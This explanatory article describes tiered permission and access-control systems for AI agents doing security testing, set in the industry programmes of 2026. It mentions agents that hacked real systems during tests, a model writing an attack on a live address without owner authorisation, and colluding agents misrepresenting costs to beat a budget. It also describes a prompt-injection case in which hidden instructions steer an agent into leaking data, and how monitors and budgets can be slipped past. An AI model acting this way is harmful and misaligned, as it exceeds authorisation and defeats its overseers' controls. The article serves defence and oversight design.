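# Tiered permission systems for AI tool actions in security work

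## What a permission system for security work has to decide

A tiered permission system for AI security work specifies what an AI model may do when it looks for software flaws, writes attack code, studies malware or changes the defences of a running system. It also specifies who the model may do this work for, on which machines, with whose approval and what record must be kept. Nobody needs vetting to ask how an old computer virus spread, but a company that wants an AI to break into a hospital network as a test has to show who it is and that the hospital agreed. Some of these rules are set by the provider, the company that supplies the model, and the rest by the operator, the organisation that puts the model to work.

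The need for such rules grew as the models became more skilled. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported results on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. By April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in real software, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The model found nearly all of them without human steering.

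### Dual use

An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow. Defenders write and run exploits to find out whether a suspected flaw can be used in an attack, because the faulty code may be unreachable or another safeguard may already stop the attack. An intruder can use the same file to break into someone else's server.

Security work is therefore dual use. As Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains, the capabilities that help a security team find and fix a vulnerability can also help a malicious actor exploit it. Even ordinary requests can be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from a developer about to repair a program or from someone planning to attack it. A system that judges only the wording of such requests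 will either help some attackers or turn away some defenders. OpenAI had already conceded in December 2025 that no system could fully prevent misuse without severely harming defensive work.

Dual use comes in degrees. Ransomware is very useful to attackers but of little use to defenders, while reading server logs helps defenders almost exclusively. The hard cases are techniques in between, such as breaking into a system or writing an exploit, which professional testers use every week to imitate attackers. Anthropic distinguishes legitimate from harmful uses of these techniques by who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A permission system has to get that information from somewhere other than the request.

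### Agents, tool calls, refusals and blocks

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is an AI model that acts in several steps by calling tools, such as a scanner, a browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). At each step, the model writes a tool call, which is a request that names a tool and its arguments, such as a scanner and the address to scan. Software around the model runs the tool and returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next call.

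The model can affect things outside itself only through tool calls, so they are a convenient point for the surrounding software to inspect a request before running it. OpenAI, describing how it runs its own coding agents, says a security team has to govern what the agents can access, when a human must approve an action, which systems the agents can reach and what records are available to explain their behaviour.

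Providers can turn down a request in two ways before any tool runs, and users often confuse them. A refusal comes from the model itself, as a result of its training, and is usually an ordinary reply, often with a safer alternative. A classifier block comes from a separate model that screens requests and answers. The user sees a warning or, in software that calls the model directly, an error code like those documented in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. A classifier can also redirect a request to another model instead of blocking it. In early 2026, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers sent suspicious traffic meant for GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which has weaker security skills.

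The distinction matters because a provider can switch off a classifier for one customer, whereas a refusal is part of the model. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often models completed a set of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing a login. With every safeguard in place, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests. For approved customers without the system-level screening, it completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. These results show that removing the classifier's block can leave the model's refusals almost unchanged. The half-point gain is weak evidence of how much a lighter classifier helps with everyday defence, because the requests came from the most sensitive end of security work.

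Refusals and classifier blocks both rely on the text of the conversation, which may contain a false claim about who owns a server.

### Access tiers and action tiers

The requester is the identified person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Two sets of rules, each written by a different organisation, govern what a requester can get done.

| | Access tier | Action tier |
|---|---|---|
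| Who sets it | The provider | The operator |
| What it fixes | Which models a requester may use and which requests a classifier blocks | Whether a tool call runs freely, waits for approval or never runs |
| When it applies | When a request reaches the model | When the agent asks to run a tool |
| What it draws on | The requester's identity, employer and line of work | The target, the environment and the terms of the current job |

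OpenAI's access tiers for security work are called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Each company runs its own checks before admitting applicants.

Action tiers are less visible, because every operator sets its own. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has the usual parts: a sandbox mode, which limits what the agent can technically do, and a separate approval policy, which sets when it must ask for permission. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials the agent can reach. The approval settings that OpenAI lists include one where Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set, one where it works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going outside it, and one where it never asks. The operator can also choose whether a person or a second AI agent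 answers these requests.

Public discussion tends to merge access to a model's capabilities with permission for an agent to act. When OpenAI widened its programme in April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. That is a fair account of access tiers, but a reader could easily take it to mean that a verified user's agent has permission to act. OpenAI rules this out in its instructions to developers, writing that trusted access "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope". Developers whose agents can take sensitive actions should compare each proposed tool call with the approved scope, deny what falls outside it and hold ambiguous or high-risk changes for a person to review. If the reviewer is unavailable, the call should not run.

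### One request under both layers

One request shows why an answer from the provider is not enough. In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks for a proof of concept, a small working exploit that demonstrates a flaw. The flaw is published and affects React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. The user says the exploit is for checking that a repair works.

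GPT-5.5 with its default safeguards either returned a block notice or refused and offered to write a version scanner or detection rules instead. For a user with trusted access, the same model built a deliberately vulnerable demonstration server, wrote the exploit and ran it against that server. The next prompt was to test the exploit on a live target at a named web address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and proposed a check that involved no exploit. The more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the live address and tried it on the local demonstration server.

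OpenAI chose these exchanges as illustrations, so they show how it intended the tiers to behave, not how reliably they do. They still show what the highest tier leaves open. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the program even though the second prompt contained only an address and a command, with no information about who owned the machine or whether the owner had agreed.

Suppose a security firm has a contract to test a clinic's booking site, and the site contains this flaw. The access tier the provider has given the firm lets its agent both write and run the exploit. The agent can reach a staging copy of the site, used to try out changes; the live site, where patients book appointments; and an outside company that processes payments. The exploit file and the firm's access tier are the same for all three targets, but the contract allows tests on the staging copy, requires approval for each test on the live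 site, and excludes the payment company. Only the firm's own action tiers can apply these different rules to what the agent does.

The firm's permissions also depend on the provider's. If the provider's classifier blocks the request for an exploit, letting the agent run anything on the staging copy makes no difference. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes the same division of labour for large consultancies and security companies. They never pass their access to the models on to customers, and they agree the boundaries of each engagement with the customer.

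### Analysing, generating and deploying

"Security access" is too broad to grant as a single permission. An agent that works with security tools may need permission to analyse, generate or deploy, and the possible damage differs in each case.

Analysing means examining what already exists, such as source code, a malware sample or a log. The main danger is that the knowledge it yields reaches the wrong people. Generating means producing something new that can run, such as an exploit, a scanner, a detection rule or a patch. Anyone who obtains a copy of the resulting file can use it for another purpose. Deploying means running or installing that file on a target, which can break the system or cause it to lose data.

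Deployment includes defensive work. OpenAI expects defenders to install firewall rules and configuration changes that limit an attack while repairs are under way. A badly written firewall rule on the clinic's live site would block patients even if nobody had attacked it.

In practice, the kinds of action overlap. Analysts sometimes run malware in a sandbox to observe it, and a scan meant only to gather information still sends traffic to somebody's machine. In OpenAI's React example, the agent with trusted access had already deployed the exploit, harmlessly, against a server it had built. A rule therefore has to name the target as well as the kind of action.

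The provider also has less control over each successive kind of action. Analysis and generation pass through the model's output, where a classifier can check them. Deployment may happen days later, when a person runs the saved file without AI, and then the only remaining safeguards are the operator's controls and the target's defences.

### Least privilege and the owner's authorisation

Both layers can follow least privilege, a long-standing rule of computer security that says to grant only what the task needs. Anthropic tells organisations with several access tiers to treat each grant like any other privileged access, to reserve the highest tier for the small group whose work the tier below still blocks, and to give no tier to employees who do no security work. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off by default in Codex even for approved users, who must switch them on before making a request.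 In the action tiers, the same rule means an agent assigned to the staging copy gets no password for the live site.

Broad permissions are more convenient, which makes the rule harder to follow. Codex has a full-access mode with no file or network boundaries and no approval prompts. In August 2026 OpenAI was strongly encouraging its security customers to switch from that mode to one in which an automated reviewer checks actions that need elevated permissions. Specialists think finer control still needs work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance among AI security priorities. They wanted permissions to be granular and governable by policy. The ranking reflects opinion, not measured benefit, and one co-author disclosed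 a stake in a company that sells oversight tools for agents.

However narrow a grant is, only the system's owner, not a provider or a security firm, can authorise an attack on the system, even as a test. OpenAI states that Daybreak does not authorise activity on systems that the customer neither owns nor has explicit permission to test. Anthropic asks companies and governments that apply on behalf of a red team (people authorised to attack an organisation's systems to test its defences) to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The applicant confirms this once, at the start, so the operator still needs the owner's permission for each job. The clinic can give that permission for its booking site but not for the payment company's servers, even though the site sends data to them all day.

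### The year 2026 in outline

Most of these arrangements are less than a year old. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI began to pilot Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic took a narrower approach on 7 April with Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations that maintain critical software. A week later OpenAI added tiers to its programme and released GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations on 2 June. Incidents in which agents under test got into real systems followed in the summer. Anthropic's *Security* page lists three cases disclosed on 30 July, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI was still investigating how its tools had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI launched Daybreak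 Blue and Daybreak Red the same day. On 6 October Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into the highest. On 5 November OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set.

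## Sorting security actions into tiers

Before an agent starts work, the operator must assign each kind of tool call to an action tier. Many organisations have not yet written these assignments down. Lenny Zeltser's guide, *Security Autonomy Matrix*, cites a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy and another 39% used it informally, with no policy.

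### Why a list of tool names fails

The simplest policy lists which tools the agent may run, for example allowing the network scanner but not the password cracker. Such a list is easy to write and enforce, but the danger of a call depends mostly on factors other than which tool it uses.

Nmap, for example, is a widely used scanner that sends traffic to a range of network addresses and reports which machines and services reply. On the tester's own lab machine, the worst likely outcome is a crashed test server. The same command may be unlawful on a stranger's network. Nmap's *Legal Issues* warns that improper use can, in rare cases, get a person sued, fired or jailed. The law also varies by place. A 2001 post on the Nmap Announce mailing list quotes a legal article about *Moulton v. VC3*, in which a US federal court found that a port scan had not accessed the other party's network. The article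 added that many state laws define access more broadly, so a scan would probably be a computer crime under them. An operator therefore needs to know who owns the network and where it is, which a list of permitted tools doesn't show.

Sorting tools by how aggressive they are helps only a little. Nmap's *NSE Categories* divides the scanner's add-on scripts into groups such as "safe", "intrusive", "dos" (denial of service, or overloading a machine) and "exploit". *Exploring the Nmap scripting module*, from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes the "safe" scripts as ones that collect basic information without altering the system or setting off alerts. That description covers a script's effect on a machine but not whether the machine's owner agreed to a scan. A script can also belong to several categories, so a rule that allows one category may admit scripts the operator meant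 to exclude under another.

The arguments of a call matter as much as its target. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a program are running. Raising the number from three to four is routine, but setting it to zero takes the service offline. For the same reason, *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of small models acting as office assistants, assigns risk tiers to the tool together with its arguments. Deleting the files that match a filter and deleting everything therefore fall into different tiers, even though both use the same tool.

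So the system should classify the whole call. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) write each call by a penetration-testing agent as a triple (τ, θ, u), where τ is the tool, θ its arguments and u the target. Fixed code outside the model, called the mediator, reads the triple and decides whether the call runs. They argue that an instruction in the model's prompt cannot do this because it does not filter what executes.

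### Five criteria

Ownership of the target comes first, because an action is forbidden if the owner has not agreed to it, even if it is a single harmless request. A low risk estimate should not override this. In *AIRGuard* (2026), a control system for agents, the risk estimate can tighten the controls on a call but can never permit a call that the task or the policy did not already cover. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) applies a similar rule to data. The party responsible for a data source limits what any agent may do with it, and the policy for a particular agent can only add restrictions.

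For targets in scope, the operator then asks whether the action changes anything. Most schemes let an agent read freely, since reading a log doesn't change it, but reading has its own risks. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft, points out that an agent with unrestricted permission to query network devices could map the entire infrastructure.

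If the action does change something, it matters whether anyone can undo the change. In the test from the *Security Autonomy Matrix*, the operator lists every change the action makes in a system and asks whether the agent could reverse each one in that same system with the authority it already has. If any change fails the test, the action counts as a deletion. Restoring from a backup does not pass, because somebody had to save the copy in advance. If it did, a team could make any dangerous action look mild by adding a recovery step, and the label would be wrong if that step failed.

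The test classifies some actions in unexpected ways. Killing a running process counts as a deletion because the contents of its memory are lost even if the service restarts, and they may have been the only evidence of an intruder. Granting a user a new permission counts as an ordinary change because the agent can withdraw it, although withdrawal does not undo what the user did in the meantime. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for judging how agents handle risk, addresses that gap because it separately assesses whether someone can restore the data and whether anyone can undo the real-world consequences.

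How far an action's effects can spread, often called its blast radius, is a separate consideration. *AURA-Eval* distinguishes harm to the component itself from the number of other systems that depend on it. A brief restart does almost no harm to a load balancer, which distributes visitors among several servers, but it may make everything behind the load balancer unreachable. SANS advises requiring a person's approval when the operator could not undo a mistake before the damage spreads, so an action that can be reversed in an hour may still be too dangerous to run without approval if the damage could spread sooner.

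The fifth criterion, whether the output would be dangerous if it leaked, covers a risk that the others miss. Writing an exploit or compiling a list of unrepaired flaws or of passwords found in old code changes nothing on any target, but an intruder could use any of these. *COAST*, the security firm Securify's scale for describing how independently security tools operate, addresses this risk with a separate set of levels for where sensitive data may go. Securify keeps those levels apart from autonomy because a tool that a person operates step by step can send a client's data to an outside service just as easily as a fully autonomous one.

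An operator still has to combine the answers. It is safer to check ownership first and then let the most worrying remaining answer set the tier. Averaging the answers would be a mistake, since four reassuring ones could conceal a permanent deletion. The *Security Autonomy Matrix* uses the same approach for an action of more than one kind. If the agent may change a record freely but needs approval to send a message, a single action that does both needs approval.

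### Four published schemes

Four recent schemes apply some of these criteria. All four assume that an organisation is looking after its own systems, so they give little guidance on targets that belong to someone else.

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) sorts actions into three tiers for a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for intrusions. Tier 1 is information gathering, such as pulling logs, and runs automatically. Tier 2 is reversible containment, such as quarantining an inbox, and runs after a second AI model, the Critic, has checked the reasoning. Tier 3 covers high-stakes actions that the system treats as irreversible, such as disconnecting a machine or shutting down part of the network, and always waits for a person's approval.

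The boundary between automatic and human-approved containment therefore depends on whether an action is reversible, which the *Security Autonomy Matrix* and Sentinel-RL judge differently. The *Security Autonomy Matrix* classes disconnecting a machine as recoverable, because the agent can reconnect it with the same product. It classes quarantining a file as a deletion, because the file can be restored only until the product empties its quarantine store, after some days. Sentinel-RL treats disconnection as irreversible but lists isolating an email as reversible. Both positions on disconnection make sense if the first refers to the network connection and the second to the work that stopped while the machine was offline. Operators who write "reversible" into a policy need to specify whether it covers the interrupted work or only the connection.

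Vallabhaneni and colleagues also contradict themselves about Tier 2. When they describe the tiers, they let reversible containment run without a person, but elsewhere they write that every configuration change needs human sign-off. Anyone adopting the scheme would have to settle this before connecting it to a live network.

Podala Narasimha sorts tools by the environment they act in as well as by what they do. His scheme is for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers.

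| Kind of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe: read data | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose: suggest or rehearse a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, and a person reviews the proposal |
| Act: make a change | Automatic | Notify | Approval |
| Destroy: delete something | Approval | Approval | Denied |

Under the "propose" row, the agent can do useful work in production without changing anything there. Podala Narasimha recommends offering a proposing version of every tool that acts, so that most repairs arrive as written changes that a person can read before they take effect and reverse afterwards. The table is simple to apply, but it depends on environments being labeled correctly. A "staging" server that shares a database with production belongs in the production column.

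The *Security Autonomy Matrix* divides actions more finely, into read, write, send, spend and delete, and assigns each type a level of autonomy in each workflow. The levels run from L0 to L4. At L0, a person does everything. At L2, a person approves each action in advance. At L3, the agent acts within set limits and a person handles the exceptions. At L4, the agent acts alone and a person audits its actions later.

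One of its sample rows covers old firewall rules. The agent may turn off a rule that nobody has used for 90 days (a write at L3), while a person approves each permanent removal (a delete at L2). If turning off a rule breaks an application, someone can turn the rule back on. Splitting the job into a reversible step and a permanent one lets the agent do most of the work alone.

The guide also sets stricter levels for agents that read untrusted material such as emails or web pages, where an attacker may have hidden instructions (prompt injection). In those workflows, every kind of action whose mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse should normally need approval. This would heavily restrict a penetration-testing agent, which constantly reads pages from its target. As an alternative, the guide suggests keeping the higher level and tightening its limits, for instance on which destinations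 the agent can reach.

Microsoft's scheme works as a series of filters. Malik and colleagues check each call by an agent at five layers, any of which can deny it:

- platform: whether the user belongs to the required security group
- tool: whether this agent may use this service
- function: whether it may perform this operation, such as reading a device's details but not changing them
- parameter: whether the values are acceptable, for example no environment whose name begins with "prod"
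- execution context: whether the circumstances allow it, for example only during an active incident and on no more than ten devices

A separate ranking covers the riskier operations. Agents have standing permission to read. To change a configuration, an agent hands the job to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have already reviewed, under permissions that last at most eight hours. Changes to production need approval from several people, and an agent cannot start that process.

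### What the schemes' results support

Only the Microsoft scheme comes with results from production. Over eight months it governed more than 20 agents working on the network of a large cloud provider. Malik and colleagues report that it allowed no unauthorised writes, blocked all 47 detected attempts to exceed permissions, and wrongly denied 0.3% of legitimate operations. The checks added about three milliseconds to each call.

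The zero mainly confirms that a ban held, because agents had no permission to write to the core platform or to network devices. It is weak evidence of how well the scheme would sort writes into safe and unsafe ones, which is the harder problem. There was also no comparison with a simpler set of rules. The pattern of denials is more useful because most came at the parameter layer, where the system checks the values inside a call. A policy based on tool names, or even on operations, would have let those calls through.

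Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested Sentinel-RL for detection and speed. On eight days of network records from Los Alamos National Laboratory that the system had not seen in training, 91% of its alarms were correct and it caught 87% of the labelled attacks. The median time from the first warning to a recommendation on an analyst's screen was 6.3 seconds. The part of the system trained on the laboratory's records chooses among five investigative steps, such as checking the firewall or giving a verdict, and none of them changes the network. The researchers therefore did not test whether Tiers 2 and 3 separate safe containment from harmful containment.

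The other two schemes have no test results. Podala Narasimha acknowledges this and proposes experiments, including counting the approvals each incident would require. The sample rows in the *Security Autonomy Matrix* contain invented values. Both schemes are useful for thinking through a policy, but neither is evidence that a given tier is safe.

### The clinic's booking site

The five criteria are enough to sort the work that the security firm's contract covers on the clinic's booking site. The table assumes the clinic has supplied the source code and asked for help with its defences.

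| Action | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the source code | Free | The clinic owns the code, and reading it changes nothing. Notes on unrepaired flaws stay in the project's own storage, because they would be dangerous if they leaked. |
| Scan the staging copy | Free | The contract covers the copy, and no patient depends on it. If the scan crashes the copy, the firm rebuilds it. |
| Write an exploit | Free, inside the sandbox | No target changes, but the file would help an intruder until the clinic repairs the live site. Copying it out of the sandbox needs approval. |
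| Run the exploit on staging | Free | The contract allows it, and the damage stays on a replaceable copy that has no link to patient records or the payment provider. |
| Run the exploit on the live site | Approval | The contract requires it. The test could stop bookings or expose records, and nobody can take back a disclosure. |
| Deploy a firewall rule on the live site | Approval | An engineer can remove the rule in seconds, but patients it blocked may already have gone without an appointment. |
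| Contact the payment provider | Forbidden | The provider has not agreed to a test, and the clinic cannot agree on its behalf. This covers even a harmless scan. |

The tier for running the exploit on the clinic's staging copy depends on how the clinic built it. If the copy's booking form still sends card details to the real payment provider, the test will reach a forbidden target. The firm has to check this before it puts the action in the free tier.

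The published schemes would treat that same run differently. In Podala Narasimha's table, it is a change in staging, so the agent would proceed and notify someone. The *Security Autonomy Matrix* classifies code by its effects and requires a person to inspect and approve every run when those effects are hard to predict. An exploit for a newly found flaw could easily fall under that rule. Microsoft's agents would hand any change to a playbook. That works well for routine network repairs but poorly for a test whose next step depends on what the last one found. The free tier is reasonable here because the copy is isolated and the clinic has agreed. On a staging server shared with other businesses, the run would need at least approval, as well as those businesses' consent.

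### Permitted steps, forbidden result

The main weakness of this approach is that a tier applies to one call at a time. Suppose the staging copy's settings file contains a working password for the live patient database. The agent is allowed to read the file and to run tests from the staging server. If one of those tests uses the password, the agent has read real patients' records without making any call that names the live site.

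*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative authorisation failure. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send it to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so a check on that call alone finds nothing wrong.

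Dividing the work among several agents makes the problem worse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes and notes that agents can together carry out an action that none of them has permission for individually. It puts creating or empowering other agents in a separate class, at the opposite end of the scale from reading. The *Security Autonomy Matrix* addresses this with a rule that an agent may not use another agent to do what it could not do itself, and warns that giving each agent its own narrow identity is not enough to enforce the rule.

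#### Budgets

The simplest remedy is a limit on the total. Podala Narasimha gives each agent a budget for tool calls, changes per period and spending. He adds a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and alerts a person after, for example, several failed repairs of the same component. *RATION* (2026), an access-control system for agents, keeps running totals and checks each proposed call against them before it runs. It blocks calls that break an explicit rule. When a call would exceed a threshold for unusual behaviour, the system holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by half to avoid constant interruptions. After four such interruptions, the threshold is about five times its original value, so a persistent agent can far exceed the level that triggered the first warning.

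Limits on each agent can also add up to far more than the organisation would accept. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents at a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. Each agent was allowed orders of up to $50,000, and a price alert prompted them all to buy at once. Every order passed its own check, yet the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48.

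Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's remedy is a single account shared by all the agents. Before an action runs, trusted software estimates how much of its cost the company could not recover, adds this to the running balance and refuses the action if the total would exceed the budget. The shared account stayed within the limit in every run of the main experiment, but it admitted only 14% of the purchases in the rush. The method also depends on accurate estimates. When colluding agents passed off final payments as refundable, the company overspent in 77% of runs. Estimation is harder in security work because there is no agreed price for a leaked patient record, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler accept that data exposure and downtime may not fit on the same scale as money.

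A more basic limitation is that budgets restrict how many calls an agent makes but not which ones, as *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out. In one of the paper's cases, an attacker's planted instruction uses up an agent's message allowance, and the system then refuses the agent's legitimate reply. A cap of 1,000 requests a day would protect the clinic's site from overload, but reading the patient database might take only one request.

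#### Limits on sequences

Rules about the order of actions can catch some of what a count misses. *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for agents, checks each call against the history of the run. Its rules can allow an action only after a specified earlier step, require a step before the agent releases a file, or block data from one source from reaching a particular destination. The clinic's policy could allow an exploit to run on the live site only after it has worked on staging, and bar the agent from sending anything outside the sandbox once it has read a patient's record.

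However, someone has to anticipate the dangerous sequence. An agent that tries many routes into a system may find one that nobody wrote a rule for, such as using the password in the settings file.

#### Tiers attached to outcomes

The alternative is to forbid an outcome rather than specific steps. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this by recording where each file came from. When an agent writes a file, the monitor treats it as possibly containing information from anything the agent read to make it. Before a consequential call, the monitor works out the combined effect of the agent's actions and compares it with the user's original restriction. It then returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record has gaps, "unknown". In the tests, it blocked both violations and unknowns.

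The tests used two small open models on office tasks such as email and procurement. Without the monitor, one agent carried out a forbidden action in 52 of 120 runs that contained an attack. With the monitor, it did so in 6, and the other agent's count fell from 58 to 7. Each agent completed only four fewer harmless tasks out of 120 with the monitor. Most of the benefit came from the monitor's memory of earlier steps. The full monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations, while a version without that memory caught 16.

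These results are encouraging, but the test was narrow. The attacks came from 24 templates, and the monitor had a complete record of what the agent did. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the record, the monitor caught 51 of the 80 violations, and blocking every unknown reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%. Penetration testing is likely to leave such gaps because an exploit runs on a machine where the operator may have no monitoring.

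Showing the history to a human reviewer also helps, though less reliably. In a separate experiment by Hossain and colleagues with 80 volunteers, those who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the original restriction and a full log in time order approved 33%, and those who saw the same facts assembled into a statement of the consequence approved 24%. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, and each approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

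## Verifying who asks and which models they may use

The action tiers for the clinic's booking site depend on the security firm having a model that will write an exploit. The standard versions of the leading models often will not, so the firm first has to join a provider's programme for verified security professionals. OpenAI and Anthropic each run one, and both changed their rules several times in 2026.

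### How a provider admits a requester

An application starts with proof of identity. Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes similar checks at OpenAI, including know-your-customer checks like those banks use. Organisations give Anthropic their legal name, address and business registration number. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a "Know Your Business" check of companies by Persona, an identity-verification firm, after which OpenAI itself assesses whether the applicant is suitable.

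These checks establish that a person or company exists, but they don't show that the applicant does security work. For its lowest tier, Anthropic accepts a description of the work. A penetration-testing firm that wants the middle tier needs one of four credentials in its own name:

- the right to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams
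- a recent credit for a flaw in the CVE catalogue
- a testing accreditation such as CREST

A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services and at least two testers with recognised certificates. It must also supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry entry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. OpenAI describes its criteria more loosely, as identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

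A thief with a stolen password could bypass all of this, so both companies also set rules for the account. OpenAI says individuals who join its programme must register at least two secure sign-in methods, including a physical security key. This small device proves the user's identity only to the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture anything useful. Enrolment switches off passwords, codes sent by email or text message, and ordinary email recovery. A user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently. OpenAI first announced the hardware requirement for 1 September 2026, and existing users then had until 1 October to comply. According to Biometric Update, members who do not comply go back to standard access.

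Providers also ask for legal promises. Members of OpenAI's programme agree to a policy against cyber abuse, which covers dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond the authorisation given. Applicants to Anthropic's programme attest that their organisation has certain security controls and accept the programme's terms. These agreements can't stop a dishonest applicant, but they give the provider clear grounds for removing one.

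Approval also covers only particular uses and accounts. At both companies, it applies to the organisation named in the application, and an administrator usually has to switch it on for chosen staff or projects. Anthropic caps the number of users in its upper tiers. If a customer of its developer console exceeds the cap, all of that customer's workspaces lose the special access until the number is back within the cap. After approval, both companies monitor for misuse, and Anthropic by default requires members to let it retain their data for that purpose.

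### OpenAI's programme

By May 2026, Trusted Access for Cyber had three levels. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use the same model with fewer classifier blocks, for work such as malware analysis and checking patches. OpenAI said safeguards at that level still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third-party systems. The third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was a limited preview for organisations that protect critical infrastructure, with uses including authorised red teaming and penetration testing.

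In OpenAI's React example, GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote an attack on a live address that the model at the middle level would not write. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

When OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red in August, Axios reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Blue removed the system-level screening from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to perform better at some specialised tasks, such as finding unknown flaws and combining them into an attack.

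OpenAI published a second comparison, using a request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Cookies can keep a person logged in to websites, so a thief could use them to enter that person's accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with the screening on or off. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also belonged to Red, refused too, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A Red customer could therefore get different answers depending on which of the tier's models they used.

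Since then, OpenAI has set the rules model by model. At the end of November they were as follows.

| Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
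| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Under these rules, a customer with only Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals on older models but not on the newest ones. A team that upgrades from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol may find that the new model refuses tasks the old one performed. A permission system that records only "Daybreak Blue" would not capture this difference, so the operator should also record the model.

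Customers in Red, the highest tier, for now need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, though OpenAI plans to extend the model to all of them. By default, software can call the model only from internet addresses that the customer has registered in advance. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the initial limit on access reflected concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if attackers obtained it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research software. OpenAI rated the model's security capabilities Critical under its own risk framework, one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber.

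### Anthropic's programme

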